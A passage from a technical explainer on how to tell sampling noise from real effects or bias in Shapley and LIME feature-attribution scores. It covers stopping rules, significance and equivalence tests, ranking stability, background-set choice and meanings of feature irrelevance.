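With regression adjustment, the trees may never split on an unused feature, which makes the first term zero. The second term can still add noise because it subtracts separate averages of $v - g$, much as SVARM subtracts separate averages of the coalition values. In the three-feature example, a tree that learned to split on features 1 and 2 could reproduce the value function exactly, which would remove the noise, but some misfit is likely with a more complicated model.

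Someone who mainly wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature, such as an auditor checking that a credit model ignores race, may therefore do better with plain order sampling than with a method that has a lower average error.

### When to stop sampling

Instead of fixing the number of samples in advance, software can keep sampling until the estimated error is small enough. With more than five features, shapr does this by default. After each batch of coalitions, it estimates the standard deviation of every score by bootstrapping, which means redrawing coalitions from those already sampled and recalculating the scores many times. It stops when

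$$\operatorname{median}_i\left(\frac{\max_j \mathrm{sd}(\phi_{ij})}{\max_j \phi_{ij} - \min_j \phi_{ij}}\right) < t$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the score of feature $j$ for input $i$. For each input, the fraction compares the noisiest score's standard deviation with the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The rule adapts one that Covert and Lee proposed for a single input with $t = 0.01$.

Jullum and colleagues demonstrate it on a model of daily bicycle rentals with seven features, explaining 146 days with $t = 0.02$. After 32 of the 128 coalitions, the fraction was 0.11, and the software estimated that 16 more would be enough. After 38, the fraction rose to 0.12, and the software estimated that it needed 58 more. The fraction met the target at 66 coalitions, about half of the total. The rise from 0.11 to 0.12 shows that the estimated error is itself noisy.

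The rule leaves small scores uncertain. For the first day, a run with 30 coalitions gave scores from −2,414 to 53 rentals. A threshold of 2% of that range allows a standard deviation of 49 rentals, or a 95% margin of 97. Two of the seven scores, −31 and 53, are smaller than that margin in absolute value. Because the rule uses the median, up to half of the days may miss the target.

A relative threshold works badly when all the exact scores are near zero. If an order sampler used this rule at (0.5, 0.5) in Främling's example, the gap between the two scores would be only noise and would shrink at the same rate as the standard error. The fraction would therefore stay around 1.4 and almost never fall to 0.02. With an absolute margin of 0.01, the sampler could stop after about 1,725 draws.

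The bootstrap in shapr measures only the error from sampling coalitions, so the rule doesn't detect error from the 1,000 random samples used to estimate each coalition's value. Goldwasser and Hooker compared three ways of estimating KernelSHAP's variance and found that bootstrapping gave nearly the same results as a formula based on the regression. The third method, which splits the coalitions into 20 groups and compares the scores between groups, was less reliable and occasionally gave very wrong estimates.

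S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) applies a stopping rule to LIME's feature selection. At each step, it tests whether the leading candidate is clearly ahead of the next one. If a new sample could easily reverse their order, it makes more perturbed copies before choosing. This can stabilise the list of selected features. However, two features with no effect have no true order, so the test may keep adding copies until it reaches a limit. S-LIME also doesn't reduce the bias from binning.

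### Predicting the scores instead of sampling them

A company that explains millions of predictions can train a neural network to predict the scores directly from the input. Researchers call such a network an amortised explainer because the computation needed to train it is spread over all later explanations. Once trained, it needs only one run per input and always returns the same scores for the same input.

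Goldwasser and Hooker say that FastSHAP, a network trained to predict Shapley values, generalises well if its training data are large and diverse. But such a network still makes prediction errors. If it gives an unused feature a score of 0.02 for some applicant, it will return 0.02 on every run, and similar applicants will probably get similar errors. Averaging repeated runs reduces sampling noise but not these errors.

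Comparing the predictions with long sampling runs for a few inputs can reveal such errors. In a model like Främling's, 1,725 draws would be enough to show that a predicted score of 0.02 for $x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5) was too high. If the model didn't use the feature at all, one draw with paired evaluation would be enough.

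## How can noise be told from a small real effect or a lasting bias?

A small score can be sampling noise, a small real effect, or a bias that more sampling would not remove. Comparing the score with its standard error helps to recognise noise but not bias, because a biased score lies more standard errors from zero as the sample grows. Främling's LIME score of −0.097, for example, was more than ten standard errors from zero, mostly because of LIME's binning.

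### Comparing a score with its standard error

The simplest check is to divide the score by its standard error. If the exact score is zero and the noise is roughly normal, this ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of runs. For Främling's published Shapley scores, the ratios are:

| Input | Feature | Score | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_1$ | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.8 |
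| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_2$ | −0.021 | 0.021 | −1.0 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_1$ | 0.065 | 0.009 | 7.2 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_2$ | 0.208 | 0.021 | 9.8 |

The first two scores could easily be noise, unlike the last two. This also holds with the larger standard errors of 0.013 and 0.030 that apply if iml first takes a random subsample.

With order sampling, a single run is enough to estimate the standard error from the spread of the differences. For other methods, it is easiest to repeat the run with different seeds. A few runs give only a rough estimate. With five, the standard deviation (sd) is typically off by about a third, and the 95% interval for the average score is $\pm 2.78\,\mathrm{sd}/\sqrt{5}$ instead of $\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{sd}/\sqrt{5}$. If five runs give 0.004, −0.002, 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001, their average is 0.002 and the interval goes from −0.002 to 0.006.

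In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) apply the same idea to the background data. They calculate Shapley values separately against each of a random sample of background rows, average them, and use the spread between rows to estimate the standard error. If each row gets its own random feature orders, the estimate also includes the noise from those orders.

For a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a score of −10 rentals with 100 random rows, and the interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign.

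The spread between rows can also show that a feature has a real effect when its average score is small. The hour's average score over all rows was only 3, but in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single row it had the largest score of the five features. The model clearly used the hour, but its positive and negative effects nearly cancelled in the average.

Paired evaluation allows a stricter check of whether a feature is unused. If the model is deterministic, one difference larger than rounding error proves that the model uses the feature. If 100 draws all give zero, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of possible draws would give a nonzero difference. This does not rule out a rare effect like the one in the fraud example.

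### Testing many features at once

A 95% interval misses the exact score in one run out of twenty. Suppose a model has 20 zero-effect features with independent noise. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

so a chart of these features would usually contain a false alarm. A bank that tests 20 such features for each of 1,000 applicants should expect about 1,000 false alarms.

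The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each feature must be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. A score that just passed the old threshold would need about 2.4 times as many draws to pass the new one.

Holm's method keeps the same guarantee but is less strict. It uses p-values, where each p-value is the probability of a ratio at least as extreme as the observed one if the exact score is zero. It sorts them from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the two smallest are 0.001 and 0.004, the first passes because it is below 0.0025, and the second fails because it is above 0.0026. Without a correction, both would count as significant. Neither method requires independent errors, so both suit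 KernelSHAP, whose errors must add up to zero.

Unused features don't add to the problem under paired evaluation, since their scores are always zero. With KernelSHAP or LIME they do.

### When does a small score count as zero?

A score that fails a significance test may still come from a real effect. The score of −0.021 in the table above has a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.02, which is compatible with an exact score of −0.04 as well as with zero. Almost any feature will fail the test if the number of draws is small enough.

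To show that a score is negligible, we first have to choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the equivalence margin. A bank might choose 0.01, or one percentage point of default risk. The score counts as negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, one for whether the score is above −0.01 and the other for whether it is below 0.01.

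The two questions, whether a score differs from zero and whether it is small enough to ignore, have independent answers:

| Score | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Negligible at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.038 | Yes | No |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.002 | 0.003 | −0.003 to 0.007 | Not shown | Yes |
| 0.008 | 0.010 | −0.008 to 0.024 | Not shown | Not shown |

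Only the last score calls for more draws. The second is a real effect, but too small for this bank to care about.

Showing that a score is negligible takes more draws than estimating it to within the same margin. For $x_2$ in Främling's example, 1,725 draws keep the score within 0.01 of the exact value in 95% of runs, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 would then succeed only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,850 draws. The analyst also has to fix the margin before looking at the scores, since almost any score can be called negligible if the margin is chosen afterwards.

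### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian version of LIME or KernelSHAP fits the same kind of weighted regression, but starts with a prior distribution that describes which scores are plausible before sampling. Combining the prior with the sampled outputs gives a posterior distribution for each score. We can use the posterior to calculate the probability that a score lies within the equivalence margin, which a significance test does not provide.

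Take the simplest case, a single score $\hat\phi$ with normal noise and standard error $s$, and a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior is then also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,\hat\phi, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2 s^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

For the score of −0.021, a wide prior with $\tau = 0.1$ gives a posterior mean of −0.020 and a 24% probability that the exact score is within 0.01 of zero. A narrow prior with $\tau = 0.02$ gives a mean of −0.010 and a probability of 42%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the prior with 100 draws, but the choice between these two priors would hardly matter with 10,000.

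A normal prior also assigns no probability to a score of exactly zero. Someone who thinks the model may ignore the feature entirely would need to add a separate probability for that score.

The regression can also give misleading intervals. An ordinary Bayesian regression treats its misfit as random noise in the outputs, but when the model is deterministic, the misfit comes from interactions between features. In the earlier three-feature example, KernelSHAP evaluates all six coalitions and gives the unused feature its exact score of zero, but residuals remain. A regression that estimates the noise from these residuals in the usual way would report a standard deviation of about 0.29 for a score that contains no error. LIME can lead to the opposite mistake, because the posterior can be narrow around the value LIME converges to even if that value is not the one we want.

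### Is the ranking stable?

Many readers care more about which features rank highest than about the exact scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed significance tests for these rankings in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

The difficulty is that the leading feature was chosen because it had the highest score. If two features have the same exact score, one of them still comes out ahead, and an ordinary one-sided test would call its lead significant too often. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore calculate how likely a lead this large would be among the cases in which that feature came first, assuming that its exact score was no higher than its rival's. In the comparison with the runner-up, this reduces to

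$$p = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For lower-ranked rivals, the formula also takes into account the scores in between.

The procedure verifies the first feature's place only if that feature scores significantly higher than every other feature at the chosen error rate $\alpha$. It then tests the second feature against all those ranked below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. Suppose four features score 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.02. The first and second differ by 0.08, which gives a p-value of 0.005. The second and third differ by 0.12, which gives 0.00002, and the third and fourth differ by 0.03, which gives 0.29. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the procedure verifies the top two places but not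 the order of the other two.

The test needs no correction for the number of competing features, because one failed comparison prevents a claim. A related test checks whether the right $K$ features are in the top group, ignoring their order. It compares each feature in the group with each feature outside it, and the user has to choose $K$ in advance.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on neural networks for five data sets with 12 to 30 features. For each data set, they explained each of 30 inputs 50 times with order sampling and 50 times with KernelSHAP. The share of runs with a wrong claim never exceeded $\alpha$ for any input, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ it was at most 4%. However, a run that verified nothing counted as correct, so the low error rates are weaker evidence that the procedures work than they may seem.

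The procedure often verified little. On the German Credit data at $\alpha = 0.05$, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, and at best it verified the first six places in the ranking. It still verified more places than an earlier method that applies Holm's correction to every pair of features.

The tests assume that errors are independent and normal, and that standard errors are known. KernelSHAP's errors are correlated, although in the experiments this seems to have made the tests only slightly too cautious. The method can also rank features by absolute score, but absolute scores near zero are neither normal nor unbiased, so the assumptions fit the top of such a ranking better than the bottom.

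Someone who gets an unclear result may be tempted to add draws until the test succeeds. This raises the error rate, since every look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Five equally spaced looks at the 5% level give a false alarm about 14% of the time. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to keep sampling safely. SPRT-SHAP replaces the p-values with a sequential test that stays valid however often one looks. StableSHAP discards the draws for two features it cannot separate and makes new ones, with a sample size chosen from the gap between their scores:

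$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2\left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

for $\alpha = 0.05$, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single differences. If two features have differences as variable as those of Främling's $x_2$ and scores 0.005 apart, each needs about 13,800 draws.

StableSHAP kept its errors within the chosen limit and often needed few draws for features that were clearly ahead. In one explanation from the Adult data, it used only the initial 100 draws for the top feature, marital status. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but on four of the five data sets it could not verify the order of the top five features for any input.

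These tests do not identify features with no effect. A feature outside a verified top five scores lower than those five, but its score could still be sizeable.

### How far do scores move when only the seed changes?

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, first measured the noise, then used it as a baseline to judge how much an explanation changes when ages are grouped into bins before being passed to the model. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult income data, kept it unchanged, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. The six versions used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or holding equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

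KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows and three repeats, and LIME used 5,000 perturbed copies and five repeats. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would have grouped the ages even in the unchanged version.

To measure the noise, Patel compared runs that differed only in their seed. For the typical person, the age score moved by 0.00036 between two KernelSHAP runs and by 0.00226 between two LIME runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the typical difference between two runs is about 0.95 standard errors, so these figures are close to the standard errors. The two figures are in different units, since KernelSHAP's scores are probabilities and LIME's are slopes per standard deviation of age. As a share of each explanation's total, LIME's scores varied about five times as much, but KernelSHAP ran the model twelve times as often.

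Patel calls this movement the seed-noise floor. The table compares it with the effect of the bins.

| Bins for age | Change in KernelSHAP score | Relative to its floor | Change in LIME score | Relative to its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
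| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

After Holm's correction, KernelSHAP's change was significantly above the noise floor in all six versions. LIME's was significantly above it only in the two versions with three bins. It was about equal to the floor with five equal-count bins and significantly below it in the other three versions. When Patel expressed the scores as shares of the total, one of LIME's two positive results fell just below the floor.

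A change below the floor, such as a LIME change of 0.0001, can still be real. Patel used the same seeds with and without the bins, so both explanations shared the same random draws, and much of the noise cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. The floor comes from runs with different draws, and comparing two such runs could not detect a change that small.

The floor probably also leaves out part of KernelSHAP's error. Patel appears to have used the same 40 background rows in every run, and if so, the floor measures only the noise from sampling coalitions. For Främling's $x_2$, choosing 40 rows at random would give a standard error of 0.034, but two runs with the same rows would agree exactly.

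A change above the floor can also have more than one cause. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, binning the ages is equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person with a slightly different age, compared with background rows whose ages have also changed. The exact scores therefore differ, and sampling more coalitions would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

### When an unused feature gets credit for a correlation

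With conditional expectations, an unused feature can have a nonzero exact score. Merrick and Taly give an example in which a moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. Of the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not.

We want to explain the recommendation for a man who lifts well. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well makes a recommendation certain. The two value functions differ only in that row:

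| What is known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, background average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Male | 1 | 1 |
| Good lifter | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, the score for lifting is

$$\phi_{\text{lift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.05$$

and being male also gets 0.05. With the background average, lifting gets zero and being male gets 0.10. With enough samples, the score of 0.05 would pass any significance test. As Merrick and Taly point out, it would also make a model that decides on sex alone look as if it relied equally on lifting.

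Researchers disagree about whether the score of 0.05 is a mistake. Some want explanations to be "true to the model", so that a feature gets credit only if changing it changes the output, while others want them to be "true to the data", so that it gets credit for what it reveals about the output.

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) takes the second side. Suppose a dataset gives each price in two currencies. One model uses mainly the first column and another mainly the second, but their predictions are identical because the columns carry the same information. The background average gives most of the credit to a different column in each model. For someone trying to learn about the world, this difference is arbitrary. Jullum and colleagues also object to the unrealistic combinations of values mentioned earlier, which were absent from the model's training data.

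The background average, by contrast, guarantees a score of zero for unused features. Whitehouse and colleagues say it has become the dominant choice, partly because it corresponds to setting a feature to a value by intervention. According to Jullum and colleagues, almost all packages other than shapr compute only this version.

Whether a nonzero score is spurious depends on what the reader wants to know. An auditor checking whether the hiring model uses lifting ability needs the score of zero. Someone guessing the model's recommendation from lifting ability alone can use the score of 0.05, because the correlation between the two is real.

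Conditional scores also have another source of error, because software has to estimate the conditional averages from limited data. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* describes a data set of 100 rows with two independent features, one of them uninformative. One outlier has a value for the uninformative feature that no other row shares, so the estimated average for that value is the outlier's own prediction. This estimate is too high by 10, and half of the error goes to the uninformative feature, which scores 5 instead of zero. Collecting more rows would reduce this error, but sampling more coalitions would not.

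The same work calls this error observation bias and contrasts it with structural bias, which comes from unrealistic assumptions such as independence. Stronger assumptions usually reduce observation bias but increase structural bias.

### An unsuitable background set

The choice of background rows can also create or hide a score. Merrick and Taly explained a low prediction for a person in the Adult data whose capital gain was zero. With real people as background, capital gain had a score of −0.03. When they drew each background value uniformly from the feature's full range, the score became −0.79. More than 90% of people in the data have no capital gain, but a value drawn this way is almost never exactly zero, so the person seemed to lack something that nearly everyone else had. The 95% intervals extended at most about 0.01 on either side of the scores, so sampling noise can't explain the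 difference.

A different background can also reveal effects. Merrick and Taly looked at a rejected loan application and compared it first with all applications and then only with accepted ones:

| Feature | Compared with all | Compared with accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

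The intervals were narrower than ±0.001, so both columns are precise, but they measure different things. Someone asking why this application failed when others succeeded would want the second column, where income and debt do matter.

Even a representative background gives low scores to common values. Suppose the moving company now recommends only men who lift well. The model uses its two inputs in the same way, and this applicant has the favourable value of both. But with the real applicants as background, being male scores 0.05 and lifting scores 0.45, because nine in ten applicants are men and only half lift well. If all four combinations of the inputs were equally common in the background, each input would score 0.375.

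Repeating the calculation with another random set of background rows does not show whether the rows come from a suitable group.

### A model that has learned a chance pattern

Linear regression, like trees, can fit chance patterns in an uninformative feature. Suppose a regression fitted to 100 people includes an irrelevant feature with a standard deviation of 1. If the unexplained part of the outcome also has a standard deviation of 1, the feature's fitted weight has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, so a weight of 0.1 would be ordinary. With that weight, a person two standard deviations above average would get a score of 0.2.

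An exact calculation or a new background set would confirm this score, but a regression fitted to another 100 people might have a weight of −0.1 and give the same person a score of −0.2. If the regression were fitted to 10,000 people, such weights would be about ten times smaller.

Retraining the model on new or resampled data is the way to detect a score that comes from a chance pattern in the training data. A real effect should keep its sign in most of the retrained models, unlike a chance pattern. It also helps to measure whether the feature improves predictions for people outside the training data.

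### Uncertainty about the population

The standard errors so far describe how close an estimate is to the exact score for one particular model. Whitehouse and colleagues instead study the score we would get from the true average outcome for each combination of features. These averages are unknown, and a trained model only approximates them. Their intervals therefore narrow with more data, but not with more coalitions.

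Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the average of $|\phi|$ or $\phi^2$ over a population. They show that if you train a model, calculate its scores and average their absolute values or squares, the model's errors carry over directly into the result. For this method to give valid intervals, the model's error would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ rows of data, which is generally impossible.

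Their solution is to add corrections. For $\phi^2$, the quantity they average is

$$\hat\phi(X)^2 + 2\hat\phi(X)\left[\psi(X, X') - \hat\phi(X)\right] + \hat\alpha(X')\left[Y' - \hat\mu(X')\right]$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated score, $\psi(X, X')$ is the score of one row compared with a single other row, and $Y' - \hat\mu(X')$ is the model's error on an observed outcome. The second term corrects errors in the estimated scores, and the third corrects errors in the model, with $\hat\alpha$ as an estimated weight.

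Suppose that everyone's exact score is 0.10, the estimate is 0.11, and the model is correct. Squaring the estimate gives 0.0121 instead of 0.0100. Adding the second term, which averages $2 \times 0.11 \times (0.10 - 0.11) = -0.0022$, brings the result to 0.0099 and reduces the error from 0.0021 to 0.0001.

With the corrections, the error in the estimated scores only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which flexible models can often achieve, although the weights and the model must be accurate enough too. The theory also requires that the data could contain any mixture of two people's values, which would not hold if one feature were an exact copy of another. The intervals apply to averages over the population, so they do not show whether one applicant's small score is real. For a single input, Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method based on smoothing, whose error shrinks more slowly than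 $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### What does it mean for a feature to be irrelevant?

A feature can be irrelevant to a model but relevant to the outcome, or the other way round. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of relevance, and the table pairs each with a way to check it.

| Meaning | The feature is irrelevant if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it alone never changes the model's output | Paired evaluation |
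| Marginal | On its own, it carries no information about the outcome | Mutual information, a measure of dependence |
| Conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | Knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the real ones but add no information about the outcome |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given type predicts equally well without it | Retraining without the feature |
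| Causal | Changing it in the real world would not change the outcome | A randomised experiment |

A feature can be irrelevant in one sense and still matter in another. If the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coin tosses, each toss is marginally irrelevant, because knowing one leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty. Neither is conditionally irrelevant, because the two together determine the outcome. If a model averages two identical columns, each is conditionally irrelevant, because the other contains the same information, but the model uses both. If a treatment works only by lowering blood pressure, it adds no information about the outcome once we know the blood pressure, even though it causes the improvement.

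Retraining without a feature can give another answer. Suppose the outcome is $x_1^2$ and a second column contains that square. The column adds no information to $x_1$, but a linear model retrained without it would be less accurate, since the model cannot square $x_1$ itself.

A feature that has no effect in one of these senses can still have a nonzero exact Shapley value. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which $x_1$ affects $x_2$, $x_2$ affects $x_3$, and $x_3$ affects the outcome. Once $x_3$ is known, $x_1$ does not improve the prediction. But a Shapley value based on prediction error also counts coalitions without $x_3$, where $x_1$ does help, so its exact score is above zero. SAGE is a method of this type, and in their simulations with such chains it gave more importance to the intermediate features than any other method they tested.

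The distinction matters for fairness. If a credit model never uses race, race gets a score of exactly zero in every run under paired evaluation, which shows functional irrelevance. The model's predictions may still differ between racial groups, because other features, such as postcode, can carry information about race. The model could therefore violate demographic parity, a common fairness criterion that requires predictions to be independent of race.
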